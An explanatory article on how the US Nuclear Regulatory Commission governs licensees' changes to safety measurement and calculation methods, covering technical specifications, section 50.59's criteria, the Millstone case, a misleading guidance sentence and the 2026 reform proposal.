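# How safety regulators handle undisclosed changes to measurement and evaluation methods

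## What is a safety measurement method, and where is it written down?

Safety regulators set limits on quantities such as the radiation dose that a nuclear plant may give its neighbours, the pressure inside a reactor vessel or the gases in a car's exhaust. A company shows that it meets a limit by measuring or calculating a value, and the result depends partly on the method it uses. Two laboratories that test the same filter at different humidities can report different figures, and two computer models can give different peak temperatures for the same accident in the same reactor. Without knowing the method, a regulator cannot be sure what a reported figure shows about the plant.

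Regulators therefore control changes of method as well. A company needs permission before making some changes. For others, it must send a report afterwards or keep a record that an inspector can ask to see. An undisclosed change is one the regulator has not heard about, whether or not the rules required disclosure. The United States is a convenient place to start because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the country's power reactors, publishes its rules, its reasons for them and much of its correspondence with plants. The problem also arises outside nuclear power, since drug makers, car makers, banks and companies that test AI models for dangerous abilities all revise the way they measure risk.

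### The parts of a safety claim

A claim that a plant is safe in some respect has a result, a method that produced it, an acceptance limit that the result must not pass, and a margin (the distance between the result and the limit). People usually quote all of these except the method.

Suppose a plant has an acceptance limit of 100 units. The licensee, the company that holds the licence and is responsible for the plant's safety, has always used a method that gives a result of 92, which leaves a margin of 8. It then adopts a new method that gives results 15% lower. The new result is about 78 and the margin is about 22, nearly three times what it was, although the plant itself has not changed.

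The extra margin matters once the licensee uses it. Suppose the licensee then runs the plant harder, which raises the underlying quantity by a quarter.

| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Plant as it was | 92 (8 below the limit) | 78.2 (21.8 below) |
| Plant after a 25% rise | 115 (15 above the limit) | 97.8 (2.2 below) |

The plant still complies under the new method, but the old method gives a figure of 115, which is well over the limit. If the licensee has retired the old method, nobody will see that figure. A parallel run, in which the licensee applies both methods to the same plant, would reveal the difference of 13.8 before anyone relied on the new method.

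A parallel run can't show which method is more accurate, and the new one may well be. Engineers who know little about a process tend to assume the worst, so their early calculations often overstate the danger. In its proposed rule of July 2026, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the NRC argues that modern computer models can be more realistic than the methods in many plants' original safety documents. But the Commission had based its licensing decisions on the conservatism of the older methods and, according to the same proposal, worded its 1999 rule on method changes to keep oversight of that conservatism. A margin of 22 doesn't by itself show whether the licensee has learned something or removed conservatism the regulator was counting on.

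According to the NRC proposal, NRC staff took the view in 1997 that comparing a result from one method with a result from another is not a valid basis for deciding whether a change needs approval. The licensee has to use the same method to calculate the situation before and after the change.

In NRC documents, "margin" can also mean the distance between an acceptance limit and actual failure. Thompson (1997), *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59*, a paper to the Commission from the agency's acting executive director, treated a margin of safety as reduced only when a change left the plant unable to meet an acceptance limit. On that reading, a rise from 78 to 99 would not reduce the margin. But where neither the licence nor the NRC's own safety evaluation stated a limit, the value the licensee had calculated in its safety analysis report would serve as the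 limit. For the invented plant that value would be 92, and a new method that gave 78 would create 14 points of room where the staff had seen none. The staff proposed this wording for public comment, and the NRC rewrote the underlying rule in 1999, so it is not current law. It does show that a calculated result can become a limit, and that much then depends on the method used to calculate it.

### Measuring and calculating

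A test method is the procedure, instrument and conditions used to measure a physical quantity. A method of evaluation is a calculation, including its models, inputs and assumptions, that produces a safety result. Licensees need calculations for results they cannot measure directly, such as the radiation dose to a family living outside the site fence or the peak fuel temperature in an accident that has never happened.

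Many results depend on both measurement and calculation. In one station's *Off-Site Dose Calculation Manual*, Part A describes how staff sample and analyse the plant's liquid and gaseous releases. Part B contains the models that turn these measurements into concentrations, alarm settings for the radiation monitors and off-site doses, so a change in either part changes the final dose. The station uses the Part B results to decide whether it has complied with its licence.

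Some of these changes look routine. A letter of 31 August 1991 enclosing *Units 2/3 Offsite Dose Calculation Manual Revision 24* (1991) lists new release points, new default flow rates for the common vent stack and new calibration constants for the radiation monitors, which the plant had updated after recent tests. A calibration constant converts an instrument's raw signal into an amount of radioactivity, so in a simple calculation a constant 15% lower gives a dose 15% lower. The licensee itself judged that the revision had no effect on the accuracy or reliability of the methods. That may be right, since plants have to recalibrate their monitors.

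### The layers of an American licence

Safety measurement methods for American reactors are written down in several kinds of document, and the kind of document determines who may change the method. These documents, together with the rules and the licensee's written commitments, make up the licensing basis, which is everything the regulator relied on in granting the licence and keeping it in force.

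The outermost layer is the engineering codes that professional bodies such as the American Society of Mechanical Engineers write. These prescribe, among other things, how to inspect and test pumps, valves and welds. The NRC adopts particular editions in section 50.55a of its regulations, which, as it explains in the 2026 proposal, makes their provisions legally binding on licensees, subject to any conditions the agency attaches. A licensee that wants to use another technique must ask the NRC and show either that the alternative gives an acceptable level of quality and safety, or that compliance would bring hardship without a compensating gain. Both criteria date from 1971. Two plants may lawfully work from different editions of the same code, because each can keep one edition as its "code of record" for a set period, which the NRC lengthened in 2024 from ten years to two consecutive inspection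 and testing intervals.

The technical specifications are the part of the licence that sets operating limits and required tests. The Atomic Energy Act requires them in every operating licence, and only the NRC can amend them. Section 50.36, titled *Technical specifications* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), requires them to include safety limits on important process variables, settings for automatic protection, limiting conditions for operation (the lowest equipment performance with which the plant may run), surveillance requirements, design features and administrative controls. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the licensee must shut it down and may not restart it until the Commission agrees.

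Test methods fit most naturally among the surveillance requirements, which cover testing, calibration and inspection. Some specifications name the test. In one of its *Generic letters*, which are circulars to all plants, the NRC asked licensees to check whether their specifications cited ASTM D3803-1989, a laboratory standard for testing the charcoal in ventilation filters that capture radioactive iodine. Plants whose specifications did not cite it were to request an amendment or propose another test protocol. When the licence names a particular edition of a test method, switching to another edition requires a change to the licence.

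The list in section 50.36 has no category for methods of evaluation. The specifications derive from the analyses in the safety analysis report, and an applicant must submit a summary of the reasons for each one (the "Bases"), but under the eCFR text, that summary is not part of the specifications. Someone who reads only the licence will find the limit and often the test, but usually not the calculation that connects them.

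### Manuals and programmes that the licensee controls

A middle layer sits between the specifications and the plant's everyday procedures. In this layer, the licence requires the licensee to have a programme, and the licensee keeps the detail in its own document.

The offsite dose calculation manual is the clearest case. In November 1978 the NRC asked every power reactor licensee to submit technical specifications on radioactive releases and to provide a dose manual for approval. Grimes's *Offsite Dose Calculation Manual (Generic Letter 79-03)* (1979) then outlined what a manual should contain. Ten years later, the NRC's *Implementation of Programmatic Controls for Radiological Effluent Technical Specifications* (1989), better known as Generic Letter 89-01, relaxed this control by allowing licensees to keep only programme-level requirements in the specifications and move the procedural detail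 to the dose manual or to a related programme for radioactive waste. Meinke and Essig's *Offsite Dose Calculation Manual Guidance* (1991) supplied model text for pressurized water reactor plants that chose to make this change.

The first part of the *Off-Site Dose Calculation Manual* (2006) for Crystal River Unit 3, a nuclear plant in Florida, contains specifications on releases and environmental monitoring that used to be in the licence. The second part contains the methods for calculating doses to the public. A plant superintendent for environment and chemistry approved revision 29 on 5 October 2006. Under the usual American specifications, such a revision takes effect once plant management approves it, and the licensee sends the NRC a copy with its annual release report.

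The core operating limits report reverses this division, moving values out of the licence while the names of the methods stay in it. Some limits depend on how the licensee has arranged the fuel, so they change at every refuelling. Since 1988 the NRC has let licensees put those values in a separate report and reissue it for each fuel cycle, so long as the technical specifications list the NRC-approved methods that produce them. This design protects better against undisclosed changes of method, because the licensee can choose new values freely only within a calculation that the regulator has already examined.

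The surveillance frequency control programme, which plants began to adopt around 2009, covers only how often the licensee performs a test. The test stays in the specifications, but its interval moves to a list that the licensee may revise by following a risk-based procedure that the NRC has accepted. Frequency matters because calibration drift goes unnoticed until the next check, so doubling the interval doubles the longest time that a wrong reading can persist.

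### The safety analysis report and the procedures beneath it

Most methods of evaluation are described in the safety analysis report, the licensee's account of the plant and of the analyses that show it to be safe. The licensee may change what the report describes without NRC approval unless the change involves the technical specifications or meets one of the criteria in section 50.59, the rule that determines when approval is needed. For changes that don't need approval, the licensee keeps a written evaluation and sends the NRC a brief summary at least every 24 months, according to the agency's instructions to inspectors, *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001). A few methods are covered by other rules, such as calculations of loss-of-coolant accidents, which come under section 50.46.

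The protection extends only to what the report describes, so section 50.59 may not cover an analysis the report never mentioned. Thompson reported in 1997 that some licensees had been deleting material from their reports because they thought it unneeded or unimportant to safety, and that no rule or guidance governed the practice. The staff's position was that a licensee could remove a description only when the plant or procedure behind it had changed. Deletions matter because once a description is gone, a later change to the thing it described may no longer count as a change to the report.

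The lowest-level documents are the licensee's internal procedures, which specify which valve to open, how long to let a sample settle and which version of a program to run. Appendix B to Part 50, a set of quality assurance criteria that the NRC's predecessor agency added in 1970, governs how licensees write, check and follow these procedures. According to NRC guidance, most technical specifications also require a plant review group to review proposed procedures. Section 50.59 also applies to procedures described in the safety analysis report. The licensee revises other procedures and files the revisions. Appendix B's age matters for calculations. According to critics whose complaints the NRC repeats in its 2026 proposal, the text does not explicitly mention software, so applicants rely on guidance that they interpret differently.

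The table gives the ordinary arrangement. Individual licences vary, older ones most of all.

| Where the method stands | Who may change it | When the NRC learns of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering codes adopted in section 50.55a | The NRC, by rulemaking; a licensee may request an alternative for its own plant | Before the change |
| Technical specifications | The NRC, by licence amendment | Before the change |
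| Offsite dose calculation manual | The licensee, with plant management's approval | Afterwards, with the yearly report on releases |
| Core operating limits report | The licensee for the values; the NRC for the listed methods | On issue, each fuel cycle; before the change for a new method |
| Surveillance frequency control programme | The licensee, by an accepted procedure | Ordinarily only if an inspector looks |
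| Safety analysis report | The licensee if section 50.59 allows it, otherwise the NRC | Afterwards, within 24 months; before the change if it needs an amendment |
| Internal procedures under quality assurance rules | The licensee | Ordinarily only if an inspector looks |

The invented plant would fall under several of these rows. Its limit of 100 would be in the technical specifications, its result of 92 in the safety analysis report, and the sampling routine used to get that result in a procedure that no one outside the plant has read.

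### The rewrite of the rules

American nuclear rules are changing in late 2026. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, directed the NRC to complete a wholesale rewrite of its regulations within 18 months, by November 2026, according to POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026). The proposal most relevant to methods came on 1 July 2026 and contains 17 separate measures in 553 pages. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that day that he wanted a final version to reach the Commission around the end of the year or early in 2027, as POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reported. As of November 2026, it still appears to be a proposal, and the arrangement in the table still appears to be the law.

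If the NRC adopts the package as drafted, several of these rules will become less strict. Licensees could request alternatives to any part of section 50.55a, including its definitions, rather than only to certain paragraphs as they can today. They could also change some methods in the safety analysis report without prior approval, provided the NRC had approved their programme for checking models. Only applicants building further copies of a design that has already been built and run could use a new Appendix T in place of Appendix B. Appendix T would include explicit requirements for software used in design and analysis. Existing plants would keep the 1970 text of Appendix B. The NRC does not list section 50.36 among the proposal's major provisions, so the technical specifications seem likely to keep their present form. The future of the dose manual is less certain, because section 50.36a,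 in eCFR's *Technical specifications on effluents from nuclear power reactors*, ties the specifications on releases to keeping them as low as reasonably achievable. Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) describes a companion proposal to delete that phrase from the radiation protection rules while leaving the numerical exposure limits unchanged.

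The parts that the NRC has finished affect the layers only slightly. An October 2026 rule lets applicants reuse evidence from military and Department of Energy demonstration reactors. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* calls it the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order. Two others affect who can examine licence amendments, including changes to the technical specifications. New hearing procedures, which apply to cases that the NRC announces from 3 December 2026, generally set a 12-month schedule for contested amendments, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). A rule of 17 November would remove the language that allows the agency to refer amendments to its independent committee of reactor safety experts, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).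 It takes effect in February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections first, and the Commission could still ask the committee for a particular review.

### Why the NRC took detail out of the licence

The middle layer is large because the NRC deliberately expanded it. The agency explained why in the Federal Register (1995), in a rule that defined what technical specifications must contain.

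Nobody had defined what belonged in the specifications, so from 1969 onwards the NRC and its licensees put nearly every operating requirement there. Licences grew longer, and applications for amendments increased several-fold. Even a trivial correction needed the same legal procedure as a change to a safety limit. The NRC thought that this distracted its own staff and the plants from the requirements that mattered. A plant that breaches a specification may also have to reduce power or shut down, which carries some risk.

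The NRC took more than a decade to act. In 1982 it proposed splitting the specifications into a class that licensees needed prior approval to change and a "supplemental" class that they could mostly change on their own. It shelved the proposal because it could not decide which specifications belonged in each class. An NRC task group and an industry committee each studied the problem and reported in 1985. The NRC then issued an interim policy in 1987, model specifications for the main reactor types in 1992, a final policy in 1993 and the binding rule in 1995.

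The rule keeps a limiting condition in the licence if it concerns any of the following: an instrument that warns the control room of serious deterioration in the reactor's coolant boundary; a starting condition that the accident analysis assumes; equipment that the plant chiefly relies on to cope with such an accident; or anything that experience or a probabilistic risk assessment has shown to be significant for public health. A licensee may, but need not, apply to move everything else into documents it controls.

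The effect on methods is uneven. Because of the criterion about starting conditions, some important inputs to a safety calculation still need the NRC's approval to change, but the calculation itself does not. A surveillance requirement stays in the licence only as long as its limiting condition does, whether or not anyone has considered the test method separately.

The NRC received only three comment letters, and one of them made the whole case against moving requirements out of the licence. The NRC had claimed that the overloaded specifications had an adverse but unquantifiable effect on safety, and the writer replied that "perhaps if it is unquantifiable, the alleged adverse impact does not really exist." The writer also feared that requirements outside the licence would be harder to enforce, that plants would give them less attention, and that the public would lose its chance to intervene,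 since people can contest a licence amendment but not a revised manual.

The NRC's answers were of mixed quality. It admitted that it could not measure the effect and said that uncertainty was no reason not to act, which is fair, though it leaves the main benefit resting on the agency's judgement. On enforcement, it replied that it requires compliance with technical specifications and "expects adherence" to commitments in documents that licensees control, which is weaker wording. It added that licensees must run their plants as the safety analysis report describes and that section 50.59 would govern any changes. On public participation, it pointed out that each transfer out of the licence would itself need an amendment, with the usual opportunity to object. But that opportunity doesn't extend to changes the licensee later makes to the requirement, which is what the writer was complaining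 about.

Also in 1995, the NRC recognized that Millstone Unit 1 in Connecticut had been refuelling in a way that its safety analysis did not cover. In the review that followed, Thompson acknowledged that licensees had not updated their safety analysis reports well enough to capture all new analyses, and that the NRC had not adequately enforced their duty to do so. The agency had been moving requirements into documents that were not reliably current, so the safety of taking a method out of the licence depends on how well the licensee maintains the report. These failures don't make the 1995 policy wrong, since Thompson also found that the system preserved safety margins where licensees applied it properly, and that problems had arisen in only a small subset of cases.

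### What the regulator knows

Suppose the invented licensee adopts the method that gives 78. The change can stand in one of four positions toward the regulator.

If the technical specifications name the old method, the NRC must approve the new one in advance. Its staff can ask for a parallel run, question the assumptions and refuse the change. If the method is in the dose manual, or in the safety analysis report where section 50.59 allows the change, the licensee may start using the new method at once and report it afterwards. The NRC may therefore, quite legally, be reading results from a method it doesn't know about for up to a year or two. If the method is only in an internal procedure, the licensee may lawfully record the change on site and send nothing to the NRC, whose inspectors will see the record only if they ask.

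In other cases, someone knows about the new method and conceals it from the regulator, perhaps by leaving out a required record or by describing the old method in a report while using the new one. To the regulator, a concealed change can look the same as one the licensee has lawfully recorded on site, since it receives no notice of either. An inspector can tell them apart by checking whether the file contains an honest record of the change. A lawful change can also become a concealed one if a manager gives a false answer when an inspector asks about it.

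A plant can also drift from its documented method by mistake, and nobody is concealing the change if nobody has noticed it. Under the NRC's 2001 guidance, a licensee that finds such a deviation and does not restore the original state must review the deviation as it would a deliberate change. Thompson had earlier set the time limit at the first reasonable opportunity to fix a known discrepancy. A licensee that passes up that opportunity has, in the staff's view, made a change "de facto" and must promptly evaluate it under section 50.59.

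## When may a licensee change a method without asking?

Before a licensee changes anything that its safety analysis report describes, it must decide for itself whether it needs the NRC's permission, under section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations, "Changes, tests, and experiments". The Atomic Energy Act requires a licence amendment for significant changes to a plant or its procedures but, as the NRC points out in its 2026 proposal, the Commission has substantial discretion over what counts as significant. The Commission has used that discretion through section 50.59.

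The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the American industry's trade association, wrote the guidance for applying the rule. NEI's *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000), the final draft of NEI 96-07, treats the rule as a test of whether a change needs regulatory review, not whether it is safe. The licensee's engineers should conclude that a change is safe before anyone applies section 50.59. A safe change may therefore still need an amendment, and not needing one doesn't show that a change is a good idea. The NRC endorsed the finished guidance in November 2000 through Regulatory Guide 1.187. Such guides describe one acceptable way to comply, and a licensee that can justify another way may use it.

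### From proposal to amendment or file

The licensee first checks whether section 50.59 applies. If the change would alter the technical specifications, the licensee needs an amendment and can stop there. If a more specific rule governs the subject, the licensee follows that rule instead. Quality assurance, security and emergency plans have their own change rules in section 50.54, and many plants have a licence condition for fire protection. Section 50.59 also does not cover the dose manual, because the technical specifications already contain the procedure for changing it. The section's test for changed methods therefore does not apply to a new dose calculation in that manual, even though the result bears on public safety.

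The licensee next screens the modification, as a first check of whether it needs a full evaluation. Under the rule's definitions, a modification counts as a "change" only if it affects a design function (a job that the safety analysis relies on equipment to do), the way the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. Replacing a worn valve with an identical one therefore needs no full evaluation, and neither does revising a calculation that the safety analysis report does not describe.

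If a change is not screened out, the licensee writes a full evaluation of it against eight criteria. If the change meets any one of them, the licensee needs an amendment.

| Criterion | The licensee needs an amendment if the change would |
|---|---|
| (i) | make an accident in the safety analysis report more than minimally more frequent |
| (ii) | make a malfunction of important equipment more than minimally more likely |
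| (iii) | more than minimally increase the consequences of an accident in the report |
| (iv) | more than minimally increase the consequences of such a malfunction |
| (v) | create the possibility of a different type of accident |
| (vi) | create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result |
| (vii) | exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material |
| (viii) | depart from a method of evaluation that the report describes |

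NEI explains that "consequences" here means radiation dose. The barriers are the metal cladding around the fuel, the boundary of the reactor's coolant system and the containment building. The first seven criteria concern what might happen at the plant, and only the eighth concerns how the licensee works that out.

The criteria are open to interpretation. On criterion (v), NEI advised that a possible break in a small pipe was not a new type of accident if the report already analysed a worse break in a larger pipe in the same area. That is sensible, but NEI's closing summary mentioned only severity, so a reader could conclude that any accident milder than one in the report didn't count as new. The NRC explained in the first revision of Regulatory Guide 1.187, *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (2019), that a licensee cannot dismiss a new kind of accident by comparing it with an unrelated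 one.

If the change meets none of the criteria, the licensee may go ahead. It keeps the evaluation, including the reasons, and reports the change in its periodic summary to the NRC. If the change meets any of them, the licensee can apply for an amendment under section 50.90 and wait, redesign the change, or drop it. Nearly the same procedure applies to spent fuel storage. When the NRC rewrote section 50.59 in 1999, it gave section 72.48, the equivalent rule for storage, identical criteria and extended that rule to companies that hold certificates for storage casks.

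### Procedures, tests and calculations

Section 50.59 covers procedures that the safety analysis report describes, including the operator response times that the analysis assumes. A licensee uses the first seven criteria to judge a new procedure by its effect on the plant.

Suppose the invented plant's report describes how technicians check a radiation monitor, and the licensee adopts a procedure that gives readings 15% lower. The licensee would consider whether the monitor had become more likely to fail, or whether a late alarm might increase doses in an accident. But it would not have to compare the old and new readings to see which were closer to the limit, because criterion (viii) requires that comparison only for calculations. Other controls may cover the new procedure, since the technical specifications sometimes name the test, but section 50.59 has no equivalent of that requirement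 for test methods.

The rule defines "test or experiment" narrowly, as running plant equipment outside the bounds of its design or in a way that does not fit the analyses in the report. A licensee that wants to see how a safety pump behaves in an unusual configuration has to evaluate the test first because nobody has analysed that configuration.

So a test's absence from the safety analysis report is a reason to review it, while a calculation's absence is a reason not to. This makes some sense, because an unanalysed test can put the reactor into an unknown state and an unrecorded calculation cannot. But the licensee may use that calculation a year later to justify a physical change, and the plant's safety then depends partly on the calculation, even if the report doesn't describe it.

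### Millstone and the 1999 amendment

The present criteria came out of a dispute that began over fuel handling at Millstone Unit 1. When a reactor refuels, operators move used fuel into a pool of water, which must carry away the heat the fuel still gives off. The plant's safety analysis assumed that operators would normally move about a third of the core. The plant routinely moved the whole core, and sooner after shutdown than the analysis assumed, so the pool had to cope with more heat. George Galatis, an engineer at the utility, pursued the matter inside the company for several years and petitioned the NRC in August 1995. *Time* put the story on its cover in March 1996.

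Millstone had changed how it refuelled but left its cooling calculation as it was, so the result no longer matched the plant's practice. Licensees' reviews under Section 50.59 were supposed to identify this kind of mismatch, and the NRC began to examine how licensees across the country were applying the rule.

The agency and the industry read the rule differently. The rule, which dated from 1962 and was revised in 1968, required approval for any change that involved an "unreviewed safety question". One part of the test was whether the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased", which literally covered an increase of any size. Industry guidance from 1989 allowed changes without approval if the increase was too small to matter, and licensees had worked that way for years. Another part was whether a change reduced the "margin of safety", which the rule defined so loosely that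 the two sides could not agree on where a margin began or ended. NEI dates the open disagreement to 1996 and maintains that licensees had generally controlled their changes well.

On 24 March 1998 the Commission directed its staff to clarify section 50.59 and to let licensees make changes that only minimally increase probability or consequences, according to the NRC's draft *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (2016). The amended rule, published on 4 October 1999, was the first change to the section in more than 30 years.

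The amendment replaced the margin-of-safety test with criteria (vii) and (viii). Two criteria were needed because a licensee can enlarge its margin on paper either by raising the limit or by adopting a calculation that gives a lower result. Criterion (vii) blocks the first when the limit protects one of the barriers, and criterion (viii) blocks the second. The Commission wrote at the time that it meant to give licensees "only a small degree of flexibility" (quoted in the NRC's 2026 proposal) where a new method moved results in the non-conservative direction.

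### What counts as a departure

Criterion (viii) applies to methods that the licensee used "in establishing the design bases or in the safety analyses". The design bases are the functions that equipment must perform and the values that bound its design. A licensee can depart from such a method in two ways, and the definition of "departure" sets a separate condition for each.

The first is to change "any of the elements of the method" described in the report, unless the results are "conservative or essentially the same". An element might be an equation, a physical constant, an allowance for measurement error or the statistical treatment of the results. The second is to switch to another method, "unless that method has been approved by NRC for the intended application."

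Under the rule, a new result is conservative if it is closer to the limit than the old one, although most people would expect the word to describe the result with more room to spare. The edition of NEI 96-07 that the NRC endorsed in November 2000 gives the example of peak pressure inside a containment building whose design limit is 50 pounds per square inch. The old method gives 45. The licensee may switch without asking to a revised method that gives 48, because that result is conservative, but needs approval for one that gives 40.

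The reason is that the new result determines how much room the licensee has for later modifications. A result of 48 reduces that room from 5 pounds to 2. A result of 40 increases it to 10, and the licensee could use the extra 5 pounds for changes to the plant that the old method would have ruled out. The rule also lets a licensee that finds a less favorable result start using it at once. It would make little sense to require approval before the licensee could acknowledge that its margin was smaller than it had thought.

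Under the same guidance, results are "essentially the same" if they differ by no more than the margin of error for that kind of analysis. Rounding, or running the same program on a different computer, would normally produce differences of this size. The licensee can determine whether results meet this standard by running both versions under the same plant conditions. It also needs to compare how the results develop over time, since two methods can produce the same peak pressure at different times. This part of the test relies on the judgement of the licensee's own engineers.

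A method is "approved by NRC for the intended application" only if the approval covers the type of analysis the licensee plans and the licensee keeps to the NRC's conditions and limits. A method approved for one reactor design may rest on assumptions that are false for another. Here too, the licensee decides whether the approval fits.

For the invented plant, with its old result of 92 and its limit of 100, the definition works out as follows.

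| What the licensee does | New result | Does it need approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Changes one element of its method | 95 | No, because the result is conservative |
| Changes one element of its method | 91.8, within the margin of error | No, because the result is essentially the same |
| Changes one element of its method | 78 | Yes |
| Switches to a method that the NRC has approved for this use | 78 | No |
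| Switches to a method that the NRC has not approved | 95 | Yes |

In the fourth row, a licensee can gain 14 units of margin without asking, so long as the NRC has already approved the method for this kind of analysis. The agency will have judged the method sound, but it will not have seen how the method changes this plant's figures. In the last row, the licensee needs approval even though the plant looks worse on paper, because the rule for switching to a different method depends on whether the NRC has approved that method, whatever the result.

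Much therefore depends on whether the licensee has changed an element of its method or switched to a different method, and the definition does not say how many elements a licensee may replace before the method counts as different. If the report sets out the equations, each one is an element, but if it only names a computer program, the licensee and an inspector can disagree in good faith about whether a new version is the same method.

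The guidance also distinguishes methods from inputs. A flow rate, a temperature or the time a valve takes to close is an input, since it describes the plant. Changing it counts as a change to the plant, which the licensee evaluates under the other seven criteria. The distinction is less clear when the report also describes how to choose the input. If the report commits the licensee to using the lowest flow rate it has measured, switching to the average changes the method, even though only one number in the calculation looks different.

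### The sentence that merged two tests

For more than 18 years, a sentence in the endorsed guidance blurred the definition. Section 4.3.8 of NEI 96-07 listed examples of changes that were not departures, including a revised method whose results were essentially the same as, or more conservative than, those of either "the previous revision of the same methodology" or another method the NRC had accepted.

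The sentence in section 4.3.8 combined the condition on results from one half of the definition with the NRC's approval from the other. Suppose the invented plant's report describes a method that gives 92, and the NRC has accepted a different method that would give 75 for the same plant. The licensee revises its own method and gets 78. The sentence appears to allow the revision because 78 is closer to the limit than 75. The rule doesn't allow it, because 78 is well below the 92 from the method in the report and the NRC has never approved the revised method.

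NRC staff found the problem while reviewing licensees' evaluations. The NRC traces the need for a correction to its March 2015 report on lessons from San Onofre, a Californian plant whose new steam generators had degraded. In its draft correction of December 2016, the NRC called the wording "potentially misleading". It said that the two halves of the definition are separate and that a licensee must use the right one. It also said that a licensee changing an element must compare its results with those of the method now in its safety analysis report. A comparison with "the previous revision" might use a version that was never in the report.

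The final guide, in May 2019, called the language "ambiguous" and kept the first point. If a licensee documents its revision as a switch to another method, it must show that the NRC approved that method for the intended use, even if the results are conservative. The guide's correction of section 4.3.8 does not repeat the second point, but the rule still refers to the method described in the updated report.

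Neither version deals with slow drift. A licensee might revise its method, find a result 1% lower, treat that as essentially the same and update its report. The updated report then becomes the baseline for the next revision. Ten such steps would take the invented plant from 92 to about 83, more than doubling its margin, though each step alone would meet the definition. A comparison with the original method would show the full difference, but the definition does not require one. The NRC's guide gives no example of a licensee doing this.

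### Is it a good rule?

The main argument for section 50.59 is that it saves licensees' and the NRC's attention for changes that matter to safety. NEI says that under the old rule, licensees prepared and the NRC reviewed amendments for many changes with little or no effect on safety. It also says that some licensees withdrew changes that would have improved their plants when they learned they needed an amendment. NEI is an interested party, and its foreword gives no figures for these claims, but they match the NRC's own 1995 view of overloaded technical specifications.

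The rule is also stricter on methods than its reputation for allowing self-approval suggests. A licensee that wants to modify the plant using 14 units of margin gained from an unreviewed calculation must first get the method approved. If it evaluates the modification with the old method instead, a 25% rise takes the result to 115, and that result requires an amendment.

One objection is that the licensee judges its own change. It decides whether a revision changes an element of a method or adopts a new method, whether two results are essentially the same, and whether an old approval fits a new use. In each case, one answer saves it months of work. A dishonest licensee could exploit this, but even honest licensees can make mistakes. The history of section 4.3.8 shows that a careful engineer could have broken the NRC's rule by exactly following guidance the NRC had endorsed. The NRC has not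 said how many licensees did so.

The other objection is more serious because it concerns methods that nobody outside the plant may ever see. Section 50.59 covers only what the safety analysis report describes, so the licensee can replace an unrecorded calculation with one that gives any result, and screening will not lead to a full evaluation. The licensee therefore has more freedom when the report contains less about its methods. The NRC later endorsed industry guidance on keeping the reports up to date, which helps with methods that belong in the report and have gone missing, but does little for those that nobody thought to include.

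### The changes proposed in 2026

No amendment to section 50.59 appears to have taken effect in 2025 or 2026, and criterion (viii) still has its 1999 wording. The NRC issued a new guide in June 2026, *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation* (2026), but a guide cannot amend a regulation. The proposal of July 2026 would change the regulation. The Federal Register published it on 16 July, with comments due by 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

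One part of the proposal would let licensees use figures from a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that estimates how often accidents would happen, to show that an increase under criteria (i) and (ii) is no more than minimal. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the NRC's independent panel of safety experts, gives the thresholds. A change would have to add less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year to the frequency of core damage, which is one extra event in two million years of operation, and less than a tenth of that to the frequency of a large early release of radioactivity. The plant's total frequency would have to stay below 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year for core damage and 10⁻⁵ for a large early release.

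This makes permission depend on another method, the risk model, which licensees revise. The committee noted that updates can move a model away from the version the NRC accepted, but thought decades of peer review showed that this was manageable. It was less comfortable with the requirement to maintain safety margins and layers of protection, for which it found little guidance. It advised the NRC to focus on licensees' judgements about that requirement when it first audits their self-approvals.

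The other part would rewrite criterion (viii). A licensee could depart from a method in its report without approval if it had shown that the new method was credible under a programme of verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. Verification checks that a program solves its equations correctly, validation compares the program's results with measurements, and uncertainty quantification estimates how large the errors in those results could be. The NRC would have to approve the programme for that method, because it does not think one generic process could suit every kind of calculation. The licensee would still have to keep a written evaluation of each change.

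The proposed wording would allow the invented plant's licensee to make the change that the present rule forbids. The licensee could revise its method, get 78 instead of 92 and use the new figure at once, provided that the method met the programme's criteria. This would apply whether the result moved towards the limit or away from it. The NRC says that its approval would rest on how a licensee selects and applies its methods, and no longer on the conservatism in a particular method.

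The NRC argues that the present rule discourages licensees from using better tools, and that other regulators are moving the same way. It cites 2023 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration on the credibility of models, and a standard that the aviation industry is developing. A method that engineers have tested against measurements, and whose errors they have quantified, deserves more trust than one whose main virtue is that it errs on the pessimistic side. But conservatism also protects against mistakes that nobody has thought of, and validation can only test a model against conditions that someone has measured, which are scarce for the worst accidents.

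The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supports the idea and thinks the approved programme would help offset the loss of detailed review. It describes the new route as being for low- or medium-risk models, but the proposed text of criterion (viii) doesn't include that limit, so it would have to come from the programme's rules or the guidance. The committee disagrees with the NRC about who would benefit. The NRC expects the change to be particularly useful for advanced reactors, whose developers could refine their methods as operating data came in. The committee thinks the change would appeal to established vendors, which have long records of tests and operation, and that developers of advanced reactors might struggle to use it because they lack such records.

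Either way, the NRC would need staff who can tell whether a programme is sound or just well presented. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* describes unusually high attrition at the agency and a White House budget proposal to cut nearly 200 more full-time posts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May 2026 that the people leaving were the most senior and experienced. A shortage of reviewers strengthens the case for sending them fewer routine amendments, but it also makes a mistaken approval more likely. Under the proposal on method changes, a single approval could cover every later revision of a method.

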